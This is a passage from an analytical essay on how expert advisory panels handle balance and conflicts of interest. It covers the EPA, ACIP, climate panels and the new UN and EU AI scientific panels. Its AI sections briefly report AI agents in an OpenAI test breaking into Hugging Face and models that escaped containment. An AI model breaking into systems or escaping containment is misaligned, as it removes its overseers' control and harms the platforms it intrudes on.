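| Experts with ties excluded | 2, 4, 6, 8, 20, 30 | None | 4 to 2 | 11.7 |

The majority is the same in all three cases, so a study of votes like Lurie's would find that the ties made no difference to the outcome. Yet the ties lower the average from just above the 10 percent limit to below it. Using the median would not prevent this kind of shift, because the median also falls, from 8 percent to 5.

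A majority vote can be more fragile than an average. If a panel is split five to four and one member lowers her estimate from 11 to 9 percent, she can reverse the majority, but the average falls by only 0.2 percentage points. Most small shifts don't change the result of a vote, whereas each one changes the average in proportion to its size.

The FDA studies also do not show whether a similar bias would appear in the probabilities experts give. In Canen and Iaryczower's model, a tie could make a member vote for a drug either by raising her estimate that it is safe or by making her more tolerant of a wrong approval. Only a change in her estimate would affect an average of honest probabilities. The organiser of an expert elicitation could distinguish these effects by asking each expert both how likely a failure is and how high a probability of failure she would accept.

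## How panels are balanced, and the fights over balance

Conflict rules exclude some candidates from a panel, but the members chosen from the rest may still all agree with one another. Advisory bodies therefore also promise balance, though none of the bodies discussed here has a formula for it. Since 2017, US courts have repeatedly had to decide what that promise requires.

### Criteria without a formula

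When the National Academies form a committee, they consider expertise, perspective, objectivity, diversity, and the inclusion of some of their own elected members. Expertise means the disciplines the task requires. Perspective means an appropriate range of outlooks on the issues, including new ones. Diversity covers race, gender, age, region, and the sectors in which people have worked.

The Academies' policy treats strong opinions as a question of objectivity, and accepts them in a candidate who remains open to changing her mind. Staff cannot observe whether she is open-minded, and few candidates would admit that they are not. Staff could look for a time when she changed her position in print, or ask what evidence would make her change it, but the policy requires neither.

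The criteria can also conflict. The Academies want a committee to reflect both the scientific communities that supply its members and the communities with a stake in the outcome. In a study of pesticide limits, the scientists might be toxicologists and epidemiologists, and the people with a stake would include farmers, farm workers and families who drink the local water. A committee of 12 cannot reflect all of them well. The Academies also look for members who can reach a consensus through respectful discussion, which may count against a persistent dissenter.

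The IPCC selects authors for their expertise, and its rules call for teams with a range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views and members from developing as well as developed countries. A team's regional balance is much easier to check than its balance of views, because the criteria do not list the views it should contain. Nationality is an imperfect substitute for views. An economist from a country that exports coal may notice costs that a colleague from a low-lying island would overlook, but two authors from different continents may have trained in the same department and hold the same opinions.

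FACA's requirement that points of view be fairly balanced is just as open to interpretation. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler*, Judge William Kayatta (2020) described a disclosure, shortly before the act, that the White House budget office had been working closely with an advisory council made up entirely of business officials from the major industries, with nobody from consumer groups, labour or small business. The points of view missing from such a council are the interests of people affected by its advice. On a scientific committee, "points of view" could instead mean the positions that researchers take in a dispute. An air pollution committee balanced by interests might seat a power company's scientist beside an environmental group's. If the main scientific dispute were about statistical methods, a committee balanced by scientific opinion might include neither.

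The complaint about the Academies' primate-research committee shows that judgments of balance depend on which experts are considered relevant. Three of the committee's four questions concerned alternatives to animals, such as tests on cell cultures and computer models. Most of the members had used animals to study disease, which is unsurprising if the relevant experts are scientists who do that work. But three members with expertise in the alternatives seem too few if the relevant experts are the people best placed to answer the four questions.

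The Animal Welfare Institute also objected that the Academies had flagged two of those three for a potential conflict because they were involved with companies that produce alternatives. The Academies had flagged none of the members who made a living from research on primates. The institute is an advocacy group, and the committee was still provisional, but the pattern fits the Academies' rules, which count paid work for an affected company as a conflict and exempt unrestricted grants awarded on merit. Each rule is defensible on its own, but together they cast doubt only on members from the side that already had fewer seats.

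### The EPA's ban on its own grant holders

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred anyone who held an EPA research grant from serving on the agency's 22 advisory committees. An accompanying memo argued that such grants could interfere with a member's independence, or appear to.

The concern had some basis. FACA includes a warning against inappropriate influence by the authority that appoints a committee, and a scientist who depends on the EPA for money may hesitate to criticise it. However, the EPA's committees had no part in awarding its grants, and the agency had long allowed grant holders to serve on them. In 2013, its inspector general had reported that the EPA did not regard a research grant as a financial conflict.

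Federal ethics rules already dealt with the risk more narrowly. In *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*, Judge David Tatel (2020) explained that advisers may usually work on general questions that affect their employer only as one of a class. A chemist at a company developing an AIDS vaccine may help write standards for all AIDS vaccine trials, but an employee of a university that receives agency grants may not help evaluate that university's performance.

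Pruitt's ban went much further, but only for scientists with EPA grants. It barred a university chemist with a grant from advising on a general pollution standard, even if the grant had nothing to do with the standard, while a chemist at a company the EPA regulates could still advise on it. The directive also exempted state, tribal and local government agencies with EPA grants, although they too might hesitate to offend a funder.

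A ban on grant holders can change a committee's balance even if the agency applies it mechanically. Suppose 100 qualified people are available for a committee on air pollution, 50 from universities and 50 from industry, and 30 of the university scientists hold EPA grants. The ban leaves 20 candidates from universities and 50 from industry, so industry's share of the pool rises from 50 to 71 percent before the agency appoints anyone.

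The scientists who challenged the ban said something similar happened at the EPA. They alleged that the ban disqualified thousands of researchers and that the number of industry-affiliated members on the agency's Science Advisory Board tripled. The court had not tested these claims when Kayatta repeated them. One plaintiff, Elizabeth Anne Sheppard of the University of Washington, had given up her role in a $3 million EPA grant on the health effects of air pollution to stay on the agency's clean air committee.

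The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Rejects Trump Reforms of EPA Science Advisory Committees* noted that Pruitt and his supporters also saw a bias towards regulation in the old committees. If they were right, the usual remedy would have been to appoint qualified people with other views. By treating the grants as a threat to independence instead, Pruitt could remove the scientists he suspected of bias without having to show that any of them held a fixed position.

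### How the courts judged the ban

Opponents brought three lawsuits and initially lost all of them. A New York judge found that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue, according to *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) by Harvard Law School's Emmett Clinic. The clinic had filed briefs against the ban. In Washington, a judge held that courts may not review comparisons of candidates' qualifications, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2019). The Massachusetts court also thought the ban was beyond review.

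In March 2020 Kayatta and two colleagues on the federal appeals court in Boston reversed the Massachusetts decision. The EPA had argued that the fair-balance requirement gave judges no usable standard. Kayatta replied that a court could use FACA's standards to review an extreme policy, such as allowing only people paid by a regulated business to serve on a committee. Agencies can lawfully balance a committee in many ways, but judges can enforce the outer limits.

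Kayatta also held that before an agency restricts membership, it must consider whether the restriction could inappropriately increase the influence of special interests. The agency must not adopt a restriction that would. He did not decide whether Pruitt's ban had this effect. Courthouse News reported that he left it to the lower court to examine whether the committees were still fairly balanced.

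Two courts ruled against the ban the following month, on narrower grounds. On April 15, the court in New York, where the plaintiffs had refiled their case, struck down the directive and called the EPA's failings in adopting it "serious". According to the National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA's Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*, the ruling stopped the EPA from using the policy to exclude grant holders as a class but did not require the agency to reopen any committee. Six days later, Tatel's court in Washington found the directive arbitrary and capricious, the legal term for a decision that an agency has not reasonably explained.

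The EPA lost mainly because it explained its ban badly. The rulings did not settle whether an EPA grant compromises a scientist's judgment, and an agency that justified a similar ban carefully might be able to keep it.

### Replacing a whole committee

An agency head can also change a committee without a new conflict rule. Under the government-wide regulations for advisory committees, members generally serve "at the pleasure" of whoever appointed them. In March 2021 the EPA's next head, Michael Regan, dismissed the members of the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee and later appointed new ones. Former advisers challenged the new committees in court for lacking members from industry, and lost. FACA does not require a seat for any particular group, so a case about one missing perspective is hard to win when the members are plainly qualified.

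Congress has sometimes limited an agency's freedom to choose panel members. The EPA administrator must choose the seven members of a panel on pesticides from 12 nominees, six named by the National Institutes of Health and six by the National Science Foundation. An administrator who disliked the panel's advice could not simply appoint allies, because other institutions choose the nominees.

On June 9, 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a prominent critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the main vaccine panel of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He cited their financial ties to the drug industry, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, an article in The Defender, a publication sympathetic to him. But declared conflicts on the panel had become rare by 2024, so the charge probably applied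 to few of those he dismissed.

Kennedy named the first replacements two days later, and others in September 2025 and January 2026. He also removed representatives of outside medical organisations from ACIP's working groups, calling the organisations "special interest groups".

The EPA's ban and the ACIP dismissals both show how a rule against conflicts can be used to remove opponents. Under a real conflict rule, officials check each person, including the replacements, for a specified type of tie. An official who dismisses everyone at once, or who counts only the ties common among people who disagree with him, is changing the panel's opinions. He may have good reasons to do so, but he should defend the change as a question of balance.

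### Expertise as a condition of balance

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued over the new ACIP. The panel has unusual power for an advisory body because most private insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends at no charge to patients. By the end of 2025, the new members had voted to weaken the recommendations for Covid-19 vaccines and hepatitis B vaccination at birth.

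On March 16, 2026, in *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Kennedy*, Judge Brian Murphy made a preliminary ruling, before a full examination of the evidence, that the groups were likely to win. He based the ruling on the fair-balance clause and left aside their claim that Kennedy had exerted undue influence.

Murphy began with ACIP's function, which is to advise on the use of vaccines. The panel's charter calls for people with knowledge or experience of immunisation, vaccine research, or assessing whether vaccines work and are safe. He then compared these requirements with the 15 members' published credentials and found that, even on a generous reading, only six had meaningful experience with vaccines.

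Six others appeared to have no relevant experience, including a paediatric cardiologist, an emergency doctor and a transplant surgeon. Another three had some, but in Murphy's view it fell short of expertise. One was a professor of operations management, and the court record showed only two papers on vaccines by him or her, both from 2025. Another had done early research on mRNA technology more than 30 years before. Only four of the 13 members Murphy examined therefore met his standard. He did not examine the two newest members but assumed that they were qualified.

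The most original part of the ruling is its argument that a panel without expertise also lacks balance. Murphy reasoned that people outside an expert community do not represent its views, so a committee of non-experts cannot balance those views however much its members disagree. For example, a panel of eight cardiologists who favour a vaccine and seven who oppose it would be almost evenly divided, but it might not represent any side of the debates among vaccine specialists.

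The medical groups had also complained that most of the new members shared Kennedy's hostility to vaccines. Murphy did not have to answer the harder question of how many critics of vaccines a balanced panel should include, because he had already found that too few members had the expertise to serve.

### The skipped selection process

Murphy treated how Kennedy had chosen the members as further evidence of imbalance. ACIP had normally taken about two years to select new members. Staff wrote to medical organisations, former members and academic centres, and candidates supplied a CV, letters of recommendation and ethics forms. A steering committee then reviewed the candidates. Kennedy had been in office less than four months when he announced his first appointments, and the health department had not published the usual call for nominations.

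ACIP's membership balance plan set out much of the normal process. It describes the expertise and perspectives the panel needs and how officials will look for them. Federal regulations required every such committee to have a plan when Kennedy began replacing the members. The government dropped that requirement effective December 16, 2025, as Murphy noted in his ruling, but ACIP's plan was still in force. An agency must also give reasons when it departs from its own procedures, and the health department had given none. Murphy therefore found that the replacement of the panel was probably arbitrary as well as unbalanced.

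Removing the requirement to have a balance plan may matter in future cases. The balance clause is so general that judges look for a more specific standard, and the agency's own plan can supply one. If an agency has no plan, critics have fewer specific commitments to cite against it. FACA still requires every committee to have a charter that specifies the expertise its members need, but an agency can describe that expertise vaguely.

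### The government's reply

The government told the court that the new ACIP was fairly balanced, that all its members had advanced degrees, and that their expertise came from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds. Its lawyers also argued that the changes in vaccine policy reflected different interpretations of the data, according to NPR's *Federal judge halts RFK Jr.'s changes to children's vaccine policies* (2026).

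Other critics objected that a judge should not assess scientists' expertise. Retsef Levi, the professor of operations management, told The Defender that he did not understand how Murphy thought himself qualified to assess the members. Robert Malone, another member whom Murphy had found to lack the necessary expertise, called the ruling judicial overreach in *The Administrative State vs. The People's Mandate* (2026).

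Their objection has some force. "Expertise in vaccines" is not sharply defined, and a tuberculosis researcher with 115 published papers, whom Murphy counted among the unqualified, could presumably follow most of the evidence on a vaccine. A panel of only vaccine specialists would also have gaps. Under ACIP's balance plan, officials should consider paediatrics, nursing, consumer issues and the views of local health departments. But Murphy took the standard from the government's own documents, which were still in force, and Kennedy himself had signed the charter.

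The count of six is less certain than the principle behind it. Murphy acknowledged that some members might have relevant experience that he had not been shown, because the government's lawyers had relied on the short biographies on ACIP's website. Aaron Siri, a lawyer who supports the dismissals, argued in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the government should have submitted the members' CVs. He also thought that the old panel had been devoted to promoting vaccines and had paid little attention to their safety, and that the new one was therefore a step towards balance. If the old panel did neglect safety, Kennedy could have added experts in vaccine safety, a field that the charter explicitly includes.

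### The appeal and a panel that cannot meet

Murphy suspended the 13 appointments and every vote the new panel had taken. The government had proposed that, if he found an imbalance, he suspend only enough members to correct it. He refused because that would have meant choosing the committee himself by vetoing individuals. He also refused to ban ACIP from meeting, but it could not meet with nearly all of its members suspended.

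The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments. In June 2026 it argued that this part of the order had no legal basis and had paralysed vaccine policy (Muyskens 2026, *RFK Jr. Urges 1st Circ. To Reinstate His Vaccine Advisers*). At a hearing in Boston on October 6, its lawyer said Kennedy could not rebuild the panel because any new appointments might be blocked too.

Some of the judges had doubts about the order. According to Cyprus Mail, David Barron, the court's chief judge, said Murphy had not explained what legal authority he had to suspend the appointments or why he needed to. Barron also found it hard to tell which harm the suspension was meant to remedy. A lawyer for the medical groups replied that the order protected public health. Barron's reported criticism concerned the remedy, so the court could restore the appointments without rejecting Murphy's view that balance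 requires expertise. The panel's votes would remain suspended in any case, because the government did not appeal that suspension.

The appeal was still pending in November 2026. By then the health department had called for new nominations, and ACIP had cancelled three meetings and scheduled its next for February 2027, according to a newsletter article critical of the ruling (Jaxen, *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*).

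A court that suspends an unbalanced panel cannot supply the advice a balanced one would have given, and the delay has affected patients. In August 2026 the FDA approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine for adults aged 50 and over, but private insurers did not have to cover it without a recommendation from ACIP. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* reported that some patients had paid for it themselves.

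### Qualified experts from one side

Expertise alone does not make a panel balanced, as a dispute over climate science shows. In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five researchers for a Climate Working Group, which wrote a report questioning mainstream findings about the harm caused by greenhouse gases. All five were well-known critics of those findings. Several had spent their careers in climate science, and the group would probably have passed a test like Murphy's. But it had no one to argue for the position that most climate scientists hold.

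Environmental groups sued under FACA, and the Energy Department dissolved the panel in September 2025. In January 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the department had violated the act. By then the report had been published, and the EPA had cited it in a proposal to withdraw the legal finding on which federal climate rules rested. A ruling on a panel's balance may do little to reduce the influence of advice it has already given.

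The National Academies carried out a rapid review of the evidence on greenhouse gases that summer, with a committee that supported the mainstream findings. In September 2025 James Comer, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, opened an inquiry into the review, which he considered partisan. The Energy Department's group and the Academies' committee faced similar accusations from opposite sides. Judging which accusation was fair requires knowing both how many critics of mainstream climate science sat on each panel and how much support those critics have among people who study the subject.

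### Choosing the reference group

A panel suffers from false balance if it gives a view so much weight that the question looks more open than it is among the relevant experts. Suppose 100 specialists estimate the chance of some harm. Ninety-five put it at 2 percent and five put it at 40 percent. An organiser who averages the answers of a smaller panel could get very different results:

| Panel | Average estimate (%) |
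|---|---|
| All 100 specialists | 3.9 |
| Ten specialists, all from the majority | 2.0 |
| Ten specialists, one from the minority | 5.8 |
| Ten specialists, five from each side | 21.0 |

The panel with equal numbers from each side produces an estimate more than five times the field's average, even though it looks the fairest to a casual observer. Choosing the ten members at random is unreliable too, because about 58 percent of such panels would have nobody from the minority. An organiser who wants to hear the minority's arguments therefore has to invite someone deliberately. She can still give that person's estimate a weight of 5 percent when she pools the estimates, which brings the result back to 3.9 percent.

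A panel can describe a minority view in its report and say how much support the view has. In its procedures, the IPCC asks authors to identify competing views that have significant scientific or technical support. This standard allows a well-argued minority position into the report without giving it half the space. It also excludes claims that are popular with the public but have no serious evidence.

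These calculations assume that everyone agrees on who the 100 specialists are, but the two sides in the disputes over primates, vaccines and climate did not. A wide definition of a specialist includes people who know little about the question, while a narrow one may favour a particular answer, because scientists who doubt that primate research is useful seldom take it up, and people who think a risk is trivial seldom spend years studying it. On AI risk, the specialists could be engineers who build the most capable systems, researchers who test them for dangerous behaviour, or experts on industrial accidents, and the typical view might differ between these groups.

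No definition of balance is neutral, so an advisory body should choose one before it picks members and publish it with its reasons. Critics can then argue about whether the definition suits the task and check the appointments against it. ACIP's charter and balance plan set out such a definition, at least roughly, which is why a judge with no training in vaccines could find that the panel did not fit it. An agency that promises only a "fair balance" can defend almost any membership by choosing the reference group afterwards.

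## The rules AI panels have adopted so far

Two official scientific panels on AI began work in 2026, one for the United Nations and one for the European Union. The EU bars people who work for AI companies from its panel. The UN only requires its members to disclose their conflicts of interest, and it appointed a research head from Google DeepMind and a research director from Meta.

### The UN panel's founding resolution

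The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in August 2025. Its 40 members assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. They publish one report a year, plus shorter "thematic briefs" when they see a need. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), has only a few rules on who may serve and how:

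- Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest with their nomination, and members must go on disclosing them during their three-year term.
- No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.
- Employees of the UN system cannot serve.
- Members serve in a personal capacity.

A conflict can include "financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality or independence", so the definition extends beyond money, as the IPCC's does. But the General Assembly did not specify who assesses disclosures, which conflicts rule out a candidate, whether members should withdraw from discussions about their employers, or whether the public may see any of the disclosed information. The resolution is stricter about donors than about members because it calls for donations to the panel to be public.

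Unless the UN asks for more than the resolution requires, candidates will also decide for themselves which of their ties count as conflicts, as they did on the IPCC's old form. Asking candidates to list their jobs, contracts and holdings would avoid this.

The limit on affiliations keeps any single employer from dominating the panel, but it does not limit the total number of members from industry. Twenty AI companies with two employees each could fill all 40 seats. Similarly, the limit on nationality does not restrict how many members work in one country. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists only two people under the United States, but eight hold posts at American universities, including members from Senegal, Iran and Latvia. These members may know their home countries well, but much of their professional life depends on American institutions.

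The rules are thin partly because governments could not agree on fuller ones. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that those countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominations, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. There was wide agreement that the panel should be independent of big technology companies, but governments settled for a vague resolution.

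At the IPCC, an assembly of member governments approves the conflict-of-interest policy. The AI panel has no such assembly, so Oweke expected its co-chairs and vice-chairs to write and administer the rules of procedure. This protects the panel from governments that might use a conflict rule to remove inconvenient scientists. But the people who write the policy will also be subject to it, with no outside body to object if it is lenient.

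### How the UN chose its members

The UN invited applications between September 25 and October 31, 2025. It received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each seat, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them. Their term began on February 12, 2026, as the IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reported.

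The criteria were expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. The members chosen were 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions, including specialists in children's rights, medicine and philosophy as well as computer science. None of the criteria concerned members' opinions about AI risk, so a panel could meet them all even if every member, or no member, expected a catastrophe.

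The US representative objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had selected the panel, the Inquirer reported. The complaint has some merit, because general criteria do not explain why one candidate succeeded and 64 others did not. But the representative also rejected ceding authority over AI to international bodies, so a more open selection might not have won American support.

Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel's only Russian member chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics and is a managing director at Sberbank, a bank that also develops AI. Without published declarations or assessments, other countries cannot tell whether the UN reviewed such ties and accepted them or never considered them.

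When he presented the list, Guterres told reporters that all members would serve "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to a United Nations transcript. That can only mean they take no instructions, because several work for companies with a stake in AI. Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Others lead or co-founded smaller technology firms. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business but now directs a research laboratory.

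Oweke found that four of the panel's 40 members have their main job at a big American technology company, and doubted that governments could protect the panel from the industry's influence. Four is not many by the standards of older bodies, since about a quarter of National Academies committee members came from industry in the late 1990s. A developer's employee may also know things about its systems that no outsider could tell the panel. But the Academies test each employee for a conflict with the particular study, and the UN resolution has no such test.

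### From a broad survey to one company's accident

Such a test might have made little difference to the panel's first publication, because few findings in so broad a survey are likely to greatly affect one company's prospects. The preliminary report of July 1, 2026 covered seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

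The panel's first thematic brief, published on September 21, was much more specific. It examined how AI agents in a test started by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. An agent is software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf without instructions at each step. According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), the panel concluded that several risk factors had combined. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

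If the panel blamed this accident on mistakes peculiar to OpenAI, competitors such as Google might benefit, but if it blamed practices common to all developers, they might all face stricter rules. Microsoft competes with OpenAI in some markets but is also a large shareholder in it. An advisory body with a recusal rule would have to decide whether employees of these companies should help write a brief on the accident, but the resolution leaves the question open. The thematic briefs also receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, according to Oweke, although they are more likely to concern a single company.

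On the day the brief appeared, a reporter asked panel members about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Barral replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist, also criticised the way people swing between doom and indifference, and Bengio, who has warned of catastrophic harm from AI, said that the problem with shouting loudly is that other people can shout too. Neither works for a large AI company, so Barral's remark is not evidence that her job at Google shaped her opinion. Her job is still a reason to want a declaration on record, because Google benefits if the public stays calm.

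### The criticism of July 2026

A week after the preliminary report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not shown how it secured its independence (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They noted that the report named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but did not give the amounts, separate money from help in kind, or describe any conditions. The report also contained no declarations of members' interests.

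Tucker and colleagues argued that the panel was asking for trust that climate scientists had had to earn through openness. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They were not hostile to the project, since one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

Leaving out the amounts is hard to defend. The resolution calls for contributions to be made public "in the interest of full transparency", but a reader who knows only a donor's name cannot tell whether it paid for a few plane tickets or most of the budget. The panel has limited control over where its money comes from. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it within existing resources. When a reporter asked at the February press conference how a system with no money would do that, Guterres said he was sure there would be many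 possibilities of finding funding. The panel may therefore find it hard to refuse a donor, which makes it more important to disclose the terms.

The critics also objected to how the panel handled disagreement. Its task includes documenting where scientists agree and disagree, but the critics thought the panel presented a consensus and said only that "no member endorses every point". That statement would be true if each of the 40 members had one small objection to the wording. It would also be true if 19 of them rejected the main finding on catastrophic risk and the other 21 had only minor objections. A government deciding whether to restrict a technology would want to know which case was closer to the truth.

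Tucker and colleagues also asked why the report emphasized the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk so much, and the harm and inequality that existing systems cause so little. They observed that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Older advisory bodies would call this a complaint about bias and balance, not conflicts of interest, and disclosing shareholdings would not answer it. The panel might have good reasons for its emphasis, since a catastrophe could do more damage than many smaller harms combined. But readers could judge those reasons only if the panel explained how it chose its topics.

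The critics also objected that the panel's claims about AI capabilities relied heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, despite the panel's own warning that the companies building AI systems conduct many of the safety assessments themselves. Excluding every member with an industry tie would not solve this, because the remaining members would still have to read the developers' results.

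Tucker and colleagues proposed several remedies:

- The panel should publish its method for weighing evidence, the threshold for a consensus and the treatment of minority positions.
- It should release summaries of its meetings, records of its deliberations and its responses to outside experts.
- Where members disagree, it should describe the competing positions and how strong the evidence is for each.
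- It should publish declarations for all members and the amounts and conditions of donations, and create a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal.
- Governments should pay into a common pool, so that no donor's money is linked to a particular report, and the UN should separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat.

Declarations should be among the easiest of these to provide, because candidates have already had to tell the UN about their conflicts. The National Academies' preference for private debate suggests that records of deliberations would be harder. A panel member employed by a company might be especially reluctant to criticise its products on the record. The panel could publish how many members supported a disputed finding, and why the others did not, without attributing remarks to individuals.

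The proposal on the secretariat reflects a worry about the UN's influence on the panel. The secretariat works under the head of the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy agenda. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". This partly answers the critics' question about whether governments can alter the reports, as they can when they approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. It leaves unclear who sets the panel's agenda and what influence the staff have when they provide "substantive support".

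The UN does not appear to have published a conflict-of-interest policy for the panel since this criticism. In late September, the panel's members page still had only short biographies, with no declarations of interest.

*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on September 25 that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. The Byline Times investigation alleged close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties are less direct than a job at one of the companies. If a foundation invests in an AI developer and also funds a professor's research, the professor may have no dealings with the developer and nothing to gain from its success, but she may not want to upset the foundation. The resolution's definition is broad enough to include this interest, but without a policy, outsiders cannot tell whether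 members had to declare it.

### The EU panel's ban on ties to AI providers

The EU's panel has more influence over individual companies. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind popular chatbots. The experts can alert the office to systemic risks and advise it on how to classify and test models. In autumn 2026 they contributed questions that the office put to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. An expert employed by either company could have helped question her own employer or its main rival.

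Article 68 of the AI Act, in the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the experts to be impartial and forbids them to take instructions from anyone. Each must draw up a public declaration of interests. The AI Office must also set up procedures to "actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest".

The detailed rules are in Article 10 of Implementing Regulation 2025/454, adopted in March 2025 (European Commission, 2025). Throughout their term, experts may not work for or have a contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models if doing so could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity. They must declare any interest that compromises these qualities or could reasonably appear to, including relevant circumstances of close family members. They must update the declaration before their appointment and whenever their circumstances change. The Commission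 can dismiss an expert who breaches these duties.

Without the condition that a contract "could affect" independence, the rule would exclude a professor who pays for a chatbot subscription, since that is a contract with an AI provider. But the condition also gives officials some discretion to decide, for example, that a small consulting fee from a company that makes AI software for farmers does not affect an expert's judgment of chatbots. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* omitted the condition and quoted the requirement as "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with such a provider", which sounds absolute.

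The four UN panel members with jobs at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce would almost certainly be ineligible in Brussels. Several other ties would not automatically disqualify an expert:

- A former employee can serve. Miles Brundage, one of the 60 experts, worked at OpenAI until 2024.
- Someone who owns shares in a developer has no employment or service contract with it, so the AI Office would have to deal with the shares through her declaration.
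- A researcher's employer may have a contract that she does not. A company might pay her university for research, or hire the testing organisation where she works to examine a model before release.

The last case may be the most important for AI, because outside testers often need the cooperation of developers, who control access to their unreleased models. If the testing organisation loses the developer's goodwill, the researcher may lose her job even though she never signed anything with the developer. As worded, the ban seems to cover only the expert's own relationships. The duty to declare is wider and should reveal such ties, but officials would still have to decide what to do about them.

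Critics doubted from the start that the AI Office could manage conflicts of interest on the panel. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and capturing academia to influence regulators indirectly, which it claimed would make managing these conflicts "impossible". It also warned that if the panel was not objectively impartial, AI companies could successfully challenge decisions in court, as had happened in a recent case about a medicine.

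The legal warning is the stronger part of this argument. A company that dislikes a decision has good reason to search the experts' declarations for a flaw, and it could object to an adviser's ties to a competitor, just as a campaign group might object to ties to the company itself. The claim that conflicts of interest cannot be managed goes too far. Disqualifying researchers for every indirect link to industry money might leave the EU with hardly anyone to appoint, but ignoring all such links would make the declarations pointless. The AI Office has to distinguish between a laboratory that depends on one company and a large university where a company once sponsored a conference.

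### Who serves on the EU panel and what they disclose

The European Commission took applications for its AI Scientific Panel from June 16 to September 14, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) set a target of 60 members, and the Commission announced all 60 on June 1, 2026. Most work in academia, and the others work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector.

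This is some evidence that a regulator can fill a large panel on advanced AI without AI company employees. But the panel's sixty qualified members may lack the detailed knowledge of unreleased models that a developer's staff have. The Commission also took almost a year to find the members.

The nationality rules may have excluded as much expertise from the panel as the ban on industry ties. Under the European Commission's regulation, at least four-fifths of the experts must be nationals of the EU or of the three other countries in the European Economic Area, with no more than three experts from any one of these countries. On a panel of 60, that leaves at most 12 places for everyone else, including Americans, Britons and Chinese, whose countries are home to many of the leading AI developers. According to the nationalities on the Commission's list, 11 of those places are filled. The Commission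 also considered gender and range of expertise but, like the UN, had no rule about the balance of opinion on how dangerous AI is.

The Commission publishes the experts' biographies and declarations of interest in a downloadable document. A journalist or a company's lawyer can compare the two and look for omissions, as they can with the European Medicines Agency's register. The UN publishes biographies but not declarations, so readers can't make the same comparison for its experts.

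Companies can formally advise the EU on AI through a separate Advisory Forum. Its members include large and small businesses, academics and civil society, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The forum resembles the specialist roles that some older bodies created for people with conflicts, except that the forum and the panel meet separately. A company engineer therefore cannot correct a technical mistake in the panel's discussion unless someone asks her, but she also has less chance to steer the discussion.

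### The International AI Safety Report and surveys of experts

Some influential judgments about AI risk come from projects outside standing panels and regulators. One is the International AI Safety Report, which surveys research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Its second full edition appeared in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and a team of researchers writes it with help from more than 100 experts. More than 30 countries and several international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel, but the chair and the writers have the final say over the text.

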